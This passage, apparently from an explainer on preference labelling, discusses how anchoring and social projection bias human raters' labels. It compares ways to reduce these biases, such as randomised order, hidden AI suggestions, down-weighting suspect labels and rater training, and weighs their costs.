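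The objection is weaker for labels that predict what other people want. Whether first-time buyers choose A is a fact about the buyers that doesn't depend on whether the banker has a settled opinion. Reducing the banker's projection can therefore bring the label closer to the buyers' actual choices, even if those choices shift somewhat with how the developer asks.

### When training adds something

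The table compares the methods. The entries for training come from laboratory tests, not from preference labels.

| Method | Effect on anchoring | Effect on social projection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Turns order effects into noise | None | Almost nothing |
| Hiding suggestions at first | Keeps them out of the first choice | None | Time to reconsider |
| Adding an opposite anchor | Reduces it, perhaps only partly | None | Loss of useful information |
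| Asking what users want, with a reminder of the rater's own tastes | None | Might reduce it | A short survey |
| Lowering β for suspect labels | Depends on whether the bias judge can detect it | Depends on whether the bias judge knows what users want | A language model's time and some trusted labels |
| Removing inconsistent raters | Helps if the anchors vary | None if the projection is steady | Repeated items and fewer raters |
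| Training | Reduces it in the laboratory | Reduces it in the laboratory | About an hour per rater, plus materials |

Randomising the order and hiding suggestions take little effort, so a developer should try them before training anyone. Training is more useful when every rater shares a bias. If all the bankers project their liking for formulas, the labels that favour A come from the same biased judgement as those that favour B, and differ only because of random variation. Giving the labels that favour A more weight produces the right order only if the bias judge had already identified that order. If the bias is so strong that every label favours B, no positive value of β can put A ahead. Training could change the bankers' judgement before they produce the labels. But hiring first-time buyers would remove the projection altogether, so training the bankers makes most sense when those buyers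 are hard to recruit.

Training may also help with anchors that a developer can't remove. Raters have to read one answer before the other, and they can't use a reference answer without seeing it. Sometimes they also need an AI's evidence to check an answer. Hiding that evidence would make the labels worse, so raters need some skill in deciding when to trust it.

Whether hiding recommendations at first takes more time than training also depends on how many items each rater judges. If reconsidering a choice takes 10 seconds, hiding them would add about 14 hours of work for a rater who makes 5,000 comparisons, far more than an hour of training, but less than two minutes for someone who checks only ten items. Trained raters would also spend extra time on each comparison if they used a technique such as looking for opposing reasons.
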